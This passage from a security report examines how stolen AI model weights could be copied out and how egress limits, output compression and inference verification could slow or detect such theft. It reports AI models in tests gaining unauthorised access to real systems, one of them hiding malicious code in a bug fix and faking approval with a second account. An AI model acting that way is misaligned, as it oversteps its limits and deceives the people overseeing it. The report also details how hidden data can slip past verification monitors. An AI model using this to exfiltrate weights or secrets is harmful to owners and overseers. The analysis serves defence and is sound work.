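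AI has also made attacks easier for people with little skill. In an earlier RAND experiment, participants with AI help did not do significantly better at hacking tasks and almost never solved the harder ones. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre et al., 2026) found that by April 2026 AI agents had made such attacks much more widely available, even to people without special expertise. RAND's 2024 scores for amateurs and lone professionals are therefore probably too low now.

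A shortage of good exploits, programs that take advantage of a flaw, used to hold back many less skilled attackers. GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* gives an example from 2017, when a group leaked exploits that the US National Security Agency had developed. Within two months, other attackers had used them in WannaCry and NotPetya, two of the most damaging computer worms ever. If AI can produce exploits of similar quality, criminals could come closer to having the large supply of zero-days that RAND attributed mainly to states.

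The rest of an intrusion is getting easier too. In its September threat report, Anthropic (2026) argued that the risk was more pronounced across the whole attack than in exploit development alone, because attackers could attack more targets, faster and with fewer resources. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company reported in July 2026 that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems in three cases during tests, after a mistake in the setup gave them Internet access.

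The UK AI Security Institute saw something similar that month, in a test where it had deliberately given the models Internet access. In ten of 122 runs, models took action against real targets. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack. According to the commentary, the model hid malicious code inside a genuine bug fix for an open-source project, then used a second account to make the change look approved, but it had chosen the wrong project. Both tests ran without the usual cyber safeguards, so they better indicate what a thief could do with stolen weights than what a paying customer could do.

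Defenders can use the same models to find flaws before attackers do. Anthropic set up Project Glasswing to secure critical software this way, and limited Mythos 5 to invited participants. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had warned US officials about the danger of cyberattacks before announcing the project. If defenders search widely used software with these models, a zero-day should stay secret for much less than the five years that RAND found in 2017.

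A newly found flaw remains exploitable until the vendor writes a patch that works and users install it. RAND's older cases show that both steps can go wrong. Microsoft took months to properly patch ProxyNotShell, a flaw in its email server software, while attackers were using it on a large scale. When vendors patch flaws in remote-access software, attackers often exploit them within days of the patch's release. A patch also helps attackers work out what the flaw was, and AI probably speeds this up. More discoveries could therefore put companies that are slow to install updates in greater danger.

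A leading AI company has an advantage over most companies because it can search its own code for bugs with its strongest models before anyone else can use them. It also has less to repair if it runs very little software near the weights. It has much less control over its cloud hosts, its suppliers and its engineers' home computers. Finding bugs also won't stop an employee from typing a password into a fake login page.

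## Limiting how fast data can leave

Limiting how fast data can leave can turn uploading the stolen weights from one of the quickest steps of a theft into the slowest. Model weights are very large, while most of a model's answers are small. If the computers that hold the weights can send out little more than the answers, even an intruder with full control of them needs a long time to copy the weights out.

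The argument usually starts from Ryan Greenblatt's *Preventing exfiltration via upload limits seems promising* (2024), in which he wrote that he was unsure who had come up with which part of the idea. In another version of the post, Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, he estimated about a 25% chance that upload limits could cheaply force thieves to get past the data centre's physical security, and about a 60% chance that they would be a useful line of defence even if they didn't guarantee this. He added that he was not a security expert.

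### RAND's limits in numbers

How long the copying takes depends on two quantities:

time = effective size of the weights ÷ outgoing rate available to the thief

The effective size is the smallest number of bytes from which the thief can rebuild a useful model. The available rate is the part of the cap the thief can use, which is less than the whole cap if answers to customers are going out at the same time. Unless stated otherwise, the times below are for a thief who can use the whole cap, so they are the shortest possible.

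RAND suggests output limits at three of its security levels. For the one-trillion-parameter model stored at 8 bits per weight, a file of 1 TB, they work out as follows:

- SL3: 1% of the weights' size a year, or 10 GB. Copying the file takes 100 years. This limit covers only one of three ways in which researchers may work with the weights, a server where they can run any code they like.
- SL4: 5% a year, or 50 GB, across all network connections. Copying takes 20 years. The data rate is about 12.7 kilobits per second, slower than a dial-up modem of the mid-1990s.
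- SL5: 50 GB a month from a completely isolated network. Copying takes 20 months.

RAND's example SL3 server can send out 400 kilobytes an hour, which RAND gives as about 100 bits per second. The correct figure is about 890 bits, or 111 bytes, per second, so RAND probably wrote bits where it meant bytes. The error doesn't affect whether the server meets the 10 GB limit, because 400 kilobytes an hour adds up to 3.5 GB a year, well under that limit.

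The quotas for individual researchers are a bigger problem. RAND suggests that each approved researcher could receive 1 GB of output a month, with a hard limit of, for example, 50 accounts. A single researcher could then take out 12 GB a year, which is more than 1% of the 1 TB file. All 50 could take out 600 GB a year, so an outsider who hijacked every account could copy the whole file in 20 months. An owner who wants to keep the total under 1% has to enforce a separate limit on all accounts combined, and most researchers would then never get their full quota.

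The SL5 allowance of 600 GB a year is looser than the SL4 limit for any model smaller than 12 TB, which includes all the open-weight models described earlier. RAND's levels are cumulative, so the SL4 limit still applies to the network connections, and the rest of the SL5 allowance is for data that people carry out. For a model larger than 12 TB, the monthly SL5 allowance is tighter than the SL4 limit and restricts the network connections as well.

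### How a thief can shrink the file

A thief can shrink the file before copying it. Storing the weights at 4 bits each halves the 1 TB file. For models that use only some of their parameters for each token, RAND thinks a quarter of the weights might be enough to provide dangerous capabilities. RAND expects thieves to find other ways to shrink the file, so it advises owners to assume an effective size of at most a tenth of the model's size in memory. For the 1 TB file, that means at most 100 GB, or 0.8 bits per weight.

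*Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) tested how small a thief could make a model. Companies normally compress models to run them more cheaply, so the compressed version has to work as it is. A thief only needs a version small enough to send, and can repair the damage from compression later.

On the victim's machine, the thief splits each layer's weights into small groups and stores each group as the number of its closest match in a codebook, a short list of typical groups. The thief then subtracts the match from the original weights and compresses the remainder the same way, for one to four rounds in total, and adds a scaling factor for each group. After the upload, the thief rebuilds approximate weights from the codebooks and trains the model a little more to recover its abilities.

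Brown and colleagues tried this on two small open-weight models from Alibaba's Qwen family and compared it with AQLM, a leading method of ordinary compression. The table gives percentage scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing earns about 25%.

| Model | Bits per weight | Compress, then retrain | AQLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B (56.5 uncompressed) | 2.03 | 55.5 | 50.7 |
| | 1.15 | 54.9 | 23.5 |
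| | 0.58 | 48.4 | 24.1 |
| Qwen2-7B (70.5 uncompressed) | 3.01 | 65.5 | 65.6 |
| | 2.26 | 61.2 | 60.3 |
| | 1.5 | 48.5 | 34.0 |

At 1.15 bits per weight, the smaller model lost only 1.6 points. The repair took one billion training tokens, about 0.01% of what the developer had used originally. Random weights that went through the same repair scored no better than guessing, so the model's abilities must have come from the compressed weights.

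Brown and colleagues call this 16-fold compression, but it is closer to 14-fold relative to a file with 16 bits per weight. The compressed file is about 3.5 times smaller than a 4-bit file, which a thief could make with standard tools.

The larger model did much worse, losing 22 points at 1.5 bits. But it received only a twentieth of the repair training, so this result doesn't show that larger models are harder to compress.

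Brown and colleagues suspect the opposite. In another family of models, the difference between the original and compressed weights shrank as the models got larger. For Meta's Llama-3-70B, it stayed very small down to 0.1 bits per weight. That would be 160-fold compression, enough to fit a 70-billion-parameter model into 875 megabytes. But they lacked the computing resources to fully evaluate the Llama models, and a small error in the weights doesn't guarantee that a compressed model still works. The 160-fold figure justifies a wide safety margin, though it is weak evidence that thieves can already compress a model that much.

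RAND's 0.8 bits lies between two levels at which the 1.5-billion-parameter model lost 1.6 and 8.1 points. Shrinking an 8-bit file tenfold therefore looks realistic for a thief who can accept some loss of quality. The next table shows how long each version of the 1 TB model would take to transfer out under RAND's limits.

| Version of the weights | Size | SL3: 10 GB a year | SL4: 50 GB a year | SL5: 50 GB a month |
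|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 bits per weight | 1 TB | 100 years | 20 years | 20 months |
| 4 bits | 500 GB | 50 years | 10 years | 10 months |
| 1.15 bits | 144 GB | 14 years | 2.9 years | 2.9 months |
| RAND's tenfold reduction | 100 GB | 10 years | 2 years | 2 months |
| 0.1 bits (no working model yet) | 12.5 GB | 15 months | 3 months | 8 days |

An owner can compensate by basing the limit on the effective size, as RAND recommends. At SL4, the limit is then 5% of 100 GB, or 5 GB a year. Copying the model again takes 20 years, but all legitimate outgoing data has to fit within a tenth of the original allowance.

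The thief also has to shrink the file on the victim's machines. Finding the codebooks takes computing power and storage that defenders might notice, although the thief could work on one piece at a time. Greenblatt considered a more drastic method: using the victim's computers to train a smaller model that imitates the large one. He thought this would be hard to hide because it would occupy many of the victim's AI chips for a long time.

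Owners can do little to make the weights harder to compress. When Brown and colleagues trained a model to resist compression, the thief's cost rose by only 3–10%. They also tested an older proposal to keep rearranging the weights in ways that don't affect the answers, so that pieces stolen on different days don't fit together. They found a mathematical way around it that takes little computation for a single layer, though recovering a whole model was much harder. They were most positive about hidden watermarks, which can show where and when a thief took a copy but don't slow the theft.

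### Why a public service needs a high cap

RAND's SL4 limit would suit a cluster that sends out very little. The text service described earlier, which generates a million four-byte tokens a second, sends out 346 GB a day, about 2,500 times what the SL4 limit allows for the 1 TB model. Under that limit, the model could produce only about 400 tokens a second, enough to write perhaps eight answers at once. If the owner raises the cap to 346 GB a day, a thief who can use all of it needs less than three days to steal the full file, or about seven hours to steal the 100 GB version.

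AI companies keep most of their traffic figures secret. *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights*, a 2026 post that builds on Greenblatt's, gives a guess of about 1 TB for both OpenAI's daily text output and the size of a leading model. With those figures, a cap just high enough for the traffic would delay a thief by about one day. A reader of the post estimated 1–10 TB for both a data centre's daily output and the size of a model.

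Greenblatt had hoped for a much better ratio. He expected the text that a company's best model produces over its lifetime to be within a few orders of magnitude of the model's own size. He reasoned that if customers wanted far more output than that, the company would do better to spend the money on training a stronger model. He imagined GPT-6 as a 100 TB model that writes a short book for every person on Earth. With very good compression, those books would take up only 10 TB.

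A reader of *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* objected that leaks from a billion user sessions a month could add up to a whole model in less than half a year. A reply under the post said that output and weights being comparable in scale is "a core assumption for the upload limiting method to make sense".

That assumption now looks wrong for popular models. The largest open-weight models of 2026 take up one or two terabytes, and a busy service may send out that much text in a few days. The assumption could still hold for a model used only by a company's staff or a few approved customers.

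Images, speech and video make the problem worse because they take up much more space than text. Brown and colleagues assumed that an average user receives ten pages of text a day, which is about 30 kilobytes. One compressed image takes up as much space as 50 days of that text. Half an hour of speech takes up 29 megabytes, and half an hour of video takes up more than a gigabyte.

They built these figures into a model of a theft in which the thief hides data in the ordinary output of 200,000 fake accounts. The target has 1.8 trillion parameters and takes up 3.6 TB at 16 bits per weight. The compressed version is 32 times smaller, which is an extreme assumption even for their own method. Their formula gives these times:

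| What users receive | Full file | Compressed file |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 6,000 days | 188 days |
| Text and images | 118 days | 3.7 days |
| Text, images and voice | 5.9 days | 4.4 hours |
| Text, images, voice and video | 3.7 hours | 7 minutes |

Brown and colleagues suggest that the owner keep the language model on separate machines from those that produce speech and pictures, and tightly limit how fast data can move between them. The language model then sends out only text, which the other machines turn into these larger formats.

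### Compressing the answers

Owners can also compress answers before sending them out, which lets them lower the cap without turning customers away. Redwood Research's version of Greenblatt's post describes a way to do this with two data centres. The inner one holds the valuable model and a copy of a weaker model. The outer one communicates with customers and holds only the weaker model, which the company could tolerate losing.

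Both sides use the weaker model to predict each token of the answer, so the inner side only has to send the information that the prediction lacks. With a technique called arithmetic coding, the cost of a token depends on the probability *p* that the weaker model gave it:

bits = −log₂ *p*

A token to which the weaker model assigned a 50% probability takes one bit to encode, and a token with a 99% probability takes about 0.014 bits. The outer side runs the same predictions, recovers the exact text and passes it on to the customer.

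The cap counts only data leaving the inner data centre, so it excludes customers' questions, which travel inwards, and any of the model's intermediate reasoning and rejected drafts that stay inside.

Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) measured how much space such methods save in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*. They tested exact compression on real conversations between people and chatbots. The ordinary compression program gzip reduced the text to 0.44 of its original size, and arithmetic coding with a general 7-billion-parameter model reduced it to 0.18. Small add-ons that adapted the model to topics such as fiction or programming reduced it to 0.09. Choosing the add-on from the customer's question alone gave 0.10.

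They then gave up on reproducing the exact text. On mathematics and programming problems, they asked the model to rewrite its answer as briefly as possible and compressed the result, which came to about 0.03 of the original. This table applies the ratios to the service that produces 346 GB a day:

| Method | Ratio | Output per day | Time to copy 1 TB | Time to copy 100 GB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No compression | 1 | 346 GB | 2.9 days | 7 hours |
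| gzip | 0.44 | 152 GB | 6.6 days | 16 hours |
| General language model | 0.18 | 62 GB | 16 days | 1.6 days |
| Language model adapted to the topic | 0.09 | 31 GB | 32 days | 3.2 days |
| Short rewrite, then compression | 0.03 | 10 GB | 96 days | 9.6 days |

For the last three methods, the real volumes would probably be about half as large. Rinberg and colleagues calculated those ratios from tokens stored as numbers of around 15 bits each, whereas the 346 GB figure is based on 32 bits of text per token.

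The thief's compression and the owner's nearly cancel out. Compressing with a model adapted to the topic reduces the data the owner sends to about an eleventh of its original size, so the limit on outgoing data can be lowered by the same factor. If the thief also shrinks the weights tenfold, copying them takes 3.2 days, compared with 2.9 days if neither side compresses anything.

Rinberg and colleagues also tried a far more extreme method, based on the game Twenty Questions. A small model attempts a problem, asks a large model ten yes-or-no questions, and then revises its answer. The large model sends ten bits, which is 0.06–0.4% of the size of a full response. This closed 23–72% of the gap between the two models on standard tests, and 7–38% on harder ones. If the method worked every time, a data cap that delays theft by one day could delay it by 250, according to *Text Compression Can Help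 Secure Model Weights*. Because it sometimes fails, a service would still need ordinary compression for the remaining questions.

Even exact compression is harder to run than the ratios suggest. Both sides have to calculate identical probabilities, but AI chips often produce slightly different results, and one mismatch can garble everything after it. Rinberg and colleagues propose restarting the code at regular intervals so that an error spoils only one block of text.

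Messages also need addresses and other overhead, which can take up more space than a few well-compressed tokens. Greenblatt suggested batching many customers' answers together. An early experiment for his post got below one bit per token. He had hoped that 0.1 bits might be possible, but thought this unlikely without further measures, such as training the large model to write more predictable text. At 0.1 bits per token, a million tokens a second would come to just over 1 GB a day, still about eight times the SL4 limit for the 1 TB model.

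### Fast, intermediate and slow theft

In the discussion under *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights*, the post's author distinguishes three speeds of theft. A fast theft is over before anyone can react. An intermediate one takes days or weeks, which gives people time to intervene. A slow one takes long enough, perhaps two years, that newer models surpass the stolen one before the theft is complete.

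In one example of a fast theft, a thief takes over 10,000 servers and sends a ten-thousandth of the weights from each. For the 1 TB file, that is 100 megabytes per server, which takes less than a second to send at one gigabit per second. A separate limit on each server wouldn't help much, because the thief could use all the servers' allowances together. The same applies to a company that runs its model in 20 data centres, each limited to sending out 5% of the file's size per year. A thief inside all 20 could take the whole file in a year.

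Capping the data rate through a shared exit can turn a fast theft into an intermediate one. Anthropic needed 90 minutes to contain the incident at its vendors. In that time, a cap of 346 GB a day would let out at most 22 GB, about 2% of the 1 TB file, whereas several full copies could leave without the cap.

But those 90 minutes came after about two weeks of unnoticed access, and an intermediate theft fails only if somebody notices it in time. Over two weeks, a cap of 346 GB a day would let out 4.8 TB. A cap of 31 GB a day would let out 436 GB, which is too little for the 4-bit file but more than four times RAND's effective size.

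Brown and colleagues estimate a thief's chance of success by assuming a fixed chance *p* of detection each day. A theft that takes *T* days then succeeds with probability (1 − *p*)^*T*. With a 0.1% chance of detection each day, a thief who needs 6,000 days succeeds about 0.2% of the time. If compression shortens the theft to 188 days, the chance of success rises to 83%. They acknowledge that a thief who sends more data may be easier to notice, which the formula doesn't account for.

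A theft will be slow only if the cap on outgoing data is very low or the thief can use only a small share of it. Another reader of the post pointed out that a thief who took all the capacity for a day would leave every customer without answers. A thief who can safely use only a tenth of the capacity needs ten times as long. But the owner has to set the cap above average traffic to handle busy periods. The solution proposed in the post is a limiter that allows short bursts but enforces a strict daily total.

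RAND's SL4 limit should make theft slow even for a patient attacker. The SolarWinds intruders went unnoticed for about 14 months. Under a cap of 50 GB a year, they could have taken about 58 GB in that time, a little over half of the 100 GB version of the model. But a slow theft is harmless only if the model loses its value before the theft is complete, which, as Nevo pointed out, depends on what the thief wants it for.

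### What Anthropic has deployed

Anthropic introduced limits on outgoing bandwidth in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections. Its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) lists these limits among more than 100 new security controls. Most of the main controls followed practices from other security-conscious organisations, but Anthropic considered the bandwidth limits more unusual and experimental, and described them as "preliminary".

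The limits were useful even in this early form. To set them, the company had to find out what data was leaving its systems and why, and this helped it detect and respond to intrusions. Unusual bandwidth use can also prompt its security systems to block the traffic.

In its announcement, Anthropic expected the limits to eventually become so low that stealing the weights before being detected would be very difficult, even for an attacker who had broken deep into its systems. The limits evidently weren't that low in May 2025. Anthropic also saw them as preparation for air-gapped networks, which it thought it might one day need for its weights.

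Anthropic has since published little that would let anyone judge the limits. Its February 2026 risk report has an appendix on weight security and, according to a reader of *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights*, refers to "multi-terabyte model weights". The August report still listed the limits. Neither the 2025 report nor the announcement gives the cap, so outsiders can't tell whether copying the weights would take hours or years.

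Anthropic has remained interested in the subject, though. Two of its employees, Nicholas Carlini and Keri Warr, co-wrote the compression paper with Rinberg.

### Why experts disagree

RAND reports a "heated debate" about output limits among the experts it interviewed. Some called them an incredibly useful way to prevent theft and said they would hardly affect legitimate use. Others thought they were ineffective and would severely harm legitimate use.

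The two sides may have had different systems in mind. The optimists are probably right about a research cluster that sends out only charts and short reports, since it could work under a limit of a few gigabytes a year, and a thief would then need decades to steal the model. The sceptics are probably right about a popular service with images and speech, which needs a limit so high that a thief could finish in days or hours.

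These limits make work harder even on a research cluster. Many existing tools for finding bugs and studying how models work give researchers full access to the weights, and RAND notes that these tools don't comply with any of its three permitted arrangements. Researchers could also use up a data quota by accident. Greenblatt proposed putting researchers' computers in the same protected building as the model, so that bulky data never has to cross the limited link.

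A hard limit on outgoing data also applies to the model's owner. At 50 GB a year, a company would need 20 years to send its 1 TB model to a new data centre, as long as a thief would need to steal it. To move it faster, the company has to make an exception to the limit or carry the weights there on a drive, and a thief can try to exploit either.

Limits are less effective when the data worth stealing is small. For example, a company may adapt a public model to its needs with an add-on of only 100 MB. *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* calculates that if the company's staff send out 1 GB of text a day, a thief who can use that capacity needs 2.4 hours to copy the add-on. RAND warns that rate limits might stop being workable if much smaller models gained dangerous capabilities.

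A cap also cannot stop an intruder from using the model inside the data centre. Greenblatt worried that attackers who controlled the data centre could run the model without any monitoring and take only its answers, which would fit through the limited link as easily as answers to customers do. He thought this was probably much less bad than losing the weights, because the owner can still end it by finding the intruder and shutting them out.

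## Stolen weights hidden in a model's normal output

An intruder who controls the servers that run a model can also use the model's answers to send out the weights. The answers have to leave the data centre, so the owner can't close this route without shutting down the service. The intruder can choose the wording of the answers to encode pieces of the weights, which a partner who receives the answers as an ordinary customer can then decode. This is a form of steganography, which means hiding data inside other data that looks normal. The proposed defence is inference verification, which recomputes a sample of the answers on a trusted machine to check that the model would have produced them.

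### Why ordinary text has room for hidden data

A choice among *N* equally likely options carries log₂ *N* bits. Language models typically choose each token from a vocabulary of more than 100,000, so an attacker who could send any token could encode about 17 bits in each one. The result would be gibberish, and a filter that measures how predictable a text is would catch it.

Text that looks natural can hide less data. For each position, the model calculates a probability for every possible token, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. A reader can't tell whether a token was picked at random or chosen by an attacker. The average randomness per token, called entropy, therefore limits how much data an attacker can hide without changing how the text looks.

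Alignment tuning, the training that turns a raw model into a helpful assistant, makes the model's output less random. *LLM Probability Concentration* (Yang, Li and Holtzman, 2025) measured this by converting entropy into an effective number of choices per token. Tuning typically cut this number by a factor of two to five. In an extreme case, at the start of answers, it fell from 12 to 1.2, or from about 3.6 bits per token to 0.26.

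If standard cryptography works, there are ways to hide data in text that no practical test of the text alone can reliably detect. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) cite this theoretical result from 2002 in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, and therefore propose removing the randomness instead.

### Recomputing the answers

The random numbers that the software uses to pick tokens aren't truly random. A formula generates them from a starting value called a seed, and the same seed always gives the same numbers. Anyone who knows the seed, the prompt and the model can work out which tokens the software should have picked. Rinberg, who also led the work on compressing answers, proposes with his colleagues to use this as follows:

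1. A trusted system records every prompt and answer, with the seed and the exact version of the model and software.
2. A separate verification server selects answers at random, so that the attacker can't predict which ones it will check.
3. The verification server runs the prompt and the finished answer through a trusted copy of the model. This gives the model's scores for the candidates at each position.
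4. It regenerates the random numbers from the seed and works out the expected token at each position.
5. It measures how far each sent token departs from the expected one. The security team investigates large or frequent departures.

With a common way of picking tokens, the software adds a random number to each candidate's score and takes the highest total:

total = score + temperature × random number

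The temperature setting controls how varied the answers are. The departure is the expected token's total minus the sent token's total, so it is zero when the two match.

Checking an answer takes less computing time than generating it, because a model has to write an answer one token at a time but can process a finished one in a single pass, typically with three to ten times the throughput. The single pass also lets the verification server judge each token given the tokens that were actually sent before it. If the server wrote its own answer from scratch, one different word would change everything after it.

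The owner can detect a large theft by checking a random sample of answers. If an attacker has tampered with 1% of answers, a sample of 460 has a 99% chance of including at least one of them. A single tampered answer may look innocent, though, and the sample would need 12,460 answers to have the same chance of including at least 100 tampered ones.

### Why the tokens don't always match

Computers round numbers, so the order in which they add them can change the result. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it adds from left to right, it gets 1,000, because rounding removes each 4. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which rounds to 1,010.

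AI chips do a huge number of such additions for each token. Their order depends on the type of chip, the software, and how many other requests the server is handling. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) changed only the load on a server running SGLang, a widely used program for serving models, and the model's answers to 33 of 1,319 school mathematics problems changed.

Rounding usually doesn't change which token is chosen, but it can when two candidates are nearly tied. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025), a companion paper to Rinberg's, found that over 98% of recomputed tokens matched, and that there were typically only two or three plausible alternatives when they didn't. An attacker can still hide data in these near-ties, because a deliberate change there looks like a rounding difference.

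Software that always adds in the same order would remove this cover, but it has run slowly. *LLM-42* (January 2026) reported that a single request needing exact reproducibility could cut the throughput of a whole batch by 56%. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) also found mismatches in the modes of SGLang and vLLM that are meant to make results reproducible. Their own software, which has a formally verified design, matched in all 5,488 comparisons but was slower than the standard modes of both programs.

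By November, Xin and colleagues had reduced the extra time per token to 4–17%. Exact matching may therefore soon be practical, but only if the verification server uses the same kind of chips and software as the server it checks. A company that rents several kinds of chips from different cloud providers would need a matching verification server for each kind.

### How much an attacker could still send

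To put a limit on the leak, Rinberg and colleagues describe a game between an attacker and a checker. The attacker receives a random string of *n* bits, which stands in for the weights, and has to encode it in an answer. The checker, which knows the seed, either flags the answer or lets it through. The attacker wins if the answer gets through and a partner outside recovers every bit. A good checker rarely flags honest answers and keeps the attacker's chance of winning close to 2⁻ⁿ, the probability of guessing the whole string.

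If the checker would accept *A* different tokens at a position, the attacker's choice among them carries at most log₂ *A* bits, however the attacker encodes the data. Where only one token is acceptable, the attacker can't send anything. For example, if two tokens were acceptable at 2% of positions and one everywhere else, the average would be at most 0.02 bits per token.

Tests of the checker used four open-weight models with 3 to 30 billion parameters, 500 prompts from real chatbot conversations, and answers of up to 500 tokens. On the largest model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, the checker cut the data an attacker could send to less than 0.5% of the maximum. That would slow a theft by a factor of more than 200, so one that would have taken two days would take over a year.

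The paper is inconsistent about its false-positive rate. The abstract puts it below 10⁻², or 1% of honest tokens, but the list of contributions gives 10⁻²%, or 0.01%. If errors were independent, a 0.01% rate would flag at least one token in about 5% of honest 500-token answers, and a 1% rate would do so in nearly all of them.

The 200-fold slowdown also depends on whether the attacker chooses the prompts. *Adversarial Entropy Inflation Against Gumbel-Based Inference Verification* (Kezins, 2026) reports 146- to 254-fold slowdowns on six models with ordinary prompts, but only 60- to 118-fold when the attacker also chose the prompts.

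These slowdowns are relative to an attacker who can send any token, at about 17 bits each, but a simple test for gibberish would already catch that attacker. With ordinary prompts, Kezins found that 0.067–0.119 bits per token could still get past the checker, which is about a quarter to a half of the 0.26 bits available in Yang's most predictable text. Verification helps much more with more varied text, but "200 times" overstates what it adds to a basic filter.

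The measured leak is an upper limit, since it applies to an outside partner who knows the seed and can calculate nearly the same probabilities as the server. Keeping the seed from the partner should make the attacker's job considerably harder, but Rinberg and colleagues could prove tighter limits only under extra assumptions.

### Combining evidence from many answers

A patient attacker can alter a model's answers so slightly that no single answer looks suspicious. The owner then has to combine weak evidence from many answers, but repeatedly running an ordinary statistical test on honest traffic will eventually raise a false alarm by chance. In *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026) designed a monitor whose chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 1%, no matter how long it runs or how often the owner checks the result.

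The monitor uses the fact that honest mismatches mostly occur at near-ties. It first measures, on traffic known to be clean, how often an answer contains a mismatch where the two leading candidates were at least a certain distance apart. For each of seven distances, it sets an upper bound *q* on the honest rate. It then keeps an evidence score for each distance, which starts at 1. After every answer, it multiplies the score by

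1 + λ(*A* − *q*)

where *A* is 1 if the answer contains such a mismatch and 0 if it doesn't. The monitor chooses λ, the size of its bet, from earlier answers only. This works like a series of bets against the server's honesty, at odds that don't favour the monitor if the server is honest. A gambler in that position has at most a one in 200 chance of ever turning 1 dollar into 200. The monitor raises the alarm when the average of the seven scores reaches 200, which gives a false-alarm risk of 0.5%. The other 0.5% allows for bounds that came out too low by chance.

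The guarantee covers false alarms, not the detection of attacks. It holds only if the prompts, model, hardware and software stay the same as during calibration and the server was clean then. If an intruder was already tampering with the answers, the monitor would treat the tampering as normal.

Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues tested the monitor on four models, using 1,000 sequences of 250 answers for each setting. They simulated an attacker who doesn't know the seed and a stronger one who does, and who can therefore confine the changes to near-ties. The table gives the rate of hidden data in bits per token and the share of sequences the monitor flagged.

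| Model | Seed unknown | Seed known, low rate | Seed known, middle rate | Seed known, high rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.105: 100% | 0.007: 0% | 0.018: 46% | 0.036: 100% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.183: 100% | 0.010: 6% | 0.026: 100% | 0.047: 100% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 0.159: 100% | 0.010: 0% | 0.024: 0% | 0.046: 2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.120: 100% | 0.007: 0% | 0.017: 0% | 0.030: 0% |

The monitor usually caught the attacker without the seed within 6 to 14 answers, and it never raised a false alarm on honest traffic. A comparison monitor, which raised the alarm at the first token that Rinberg's scheme would class as dangerous, missed this attacker every time and gave false alarms in at least 98% of honest sequences. The comparison is a little unfair, because Rinberg and colleagues had not specified how to combine results from many tokens.

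Against an attacker with the seed, the monitor did well on two models but almost completely failed on OLMoE-1B-7B and Qwen3-30B-A3B. These are mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. About 1.7% of their honest tokens failed to match, compared with about 0.5% for the other two models, and this made hidden data harder to detect. The extra mismatches may occur because tiny rounding differences change which parameters the model uses, but four models are too few to confirm this.

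The monitor set its bounds from only 125 calibration answers, which probably made it weaker than it needs to be. With so few, even a kind of mismatch that never occurs in them gets an upper bound of about 5.6%. A company with millions of clean answers could set much tighter bounds and would probably detect slower leaks.

### A terabyte and a 256-bit key

A few hundredths of a bit per token is a very slow way to steal a large model. At 0.03 bits per token, the 1 TB file requires:

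8 × 10¹² bits ÷ 0.03 bits per token ≈ 2.7 × 10¹⁴ tokens

The service described earlier, which generates a million tokens a second, would take about eight and a half years to send that many. The next table compares this with the other rates, assuming the attacker can use every answer. The 100 GB column is for weights shrunk to the effective size RAND advises owners to assume.

| Situation | Bits per token | Hidden data per day | Time for 1 TB | Time for 100 GB |
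|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker can send any token | 17 | 184 GB | 5.4 days | 13 hours |
| Natural text, 1.2 effective choices | 0.26 | 2.8 GB | 1 year | 5 weeks |
| Verification at 0.5% of the maximum | 0.085 | 918 MB | 3 years | 3.6 months |
| Near the highest rate missed on Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.03 | 324 MB | 8.5 years | 10 months |
| A rate mostly missed on all four models | 0.01 | 108 MB | 25 years | 2.5 years |

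Ten months to steal the smaller file is not long enough to be safe, since the SolarWinds intruders went unnoticed for about 14 months. If the service sent out three times as much text, the theft would take a little over three months. Verification therefore works best together with a low egress limit, which reduces the number of tokens available to the attacker.

The monitor would also have far more than 250 answers to check. Sending 1 TB at 0.03 bits per token takes roughly a trillion answers as long as those in the experiment. With that many answers, even slightly more mismatches than the honest bounds allow should eventually trigger the alarm. But if the attacker stays below those bounds, the evidence never builds up.

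A short secret, such as a typical 256-bit encryption key, takes far fewer answers to leak than a model's weights. An attacker who knows the seed could hide the key in about 8,400 tokens, or 30 answers, at the highest rate tested for such an attacker on Qwen3-30B-A3B, and in about 134 answers at the lowest. The monitor raised no alarm at either rate within 250 answers. If the owner verified only one answer in a thousand, there would be a 3% chance of checking any of the 30.

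Detecting the leak afterwards doesn't help much if a decryption key is already out, and the key can be worth as much as the weights to someone who holds an encrypted copy of them. The owner could hold back each answer until it passes the check, but checking all traffic would take roughly a tenth to a third as much computation as generating it. Changes that pass as rounding differences would still get through. Rinberg and colleagues suggest having the server settle near-ties by a fixed rule, such as alphabetical order, which would leave fewer places to hide data. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues acknowledge that their monitor doesn't prevent the theft of small secrets.

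### What verification depends on

An intruder who has taken over the servers that run the model may be able to take over the verification server too. The verification server also holds a copy of the weights, so it is another target for thieves. But it only has to report whether answers passed, so its outgoing connection can be extremely slow. Because it doesn't have to keep up with customers, the owner can isolate it almost completely and run simple, closely reviewed software on it.

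Running the check on different chips and software from the main servers would make it harder for one flaw to compromise both. But it would also increase the number of honest mismatches and rule out exact matching.

The check fails if a compromised server can write the log itself, because it could record an honest answer and send a different one. It also fails if the server can influence the seeds, because the recomputed answer would then match even though the attacker had chosen it. *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* (Petrie and Mühlhäuser, 2026) proposes a device that all traffic has to pass through and that records a cryptographic fingerprint of it. The device was designed for agreements about the use of AI computers, where neither side trusts the other's hardware, but it would also suit a company that no longer trusts its own servers.

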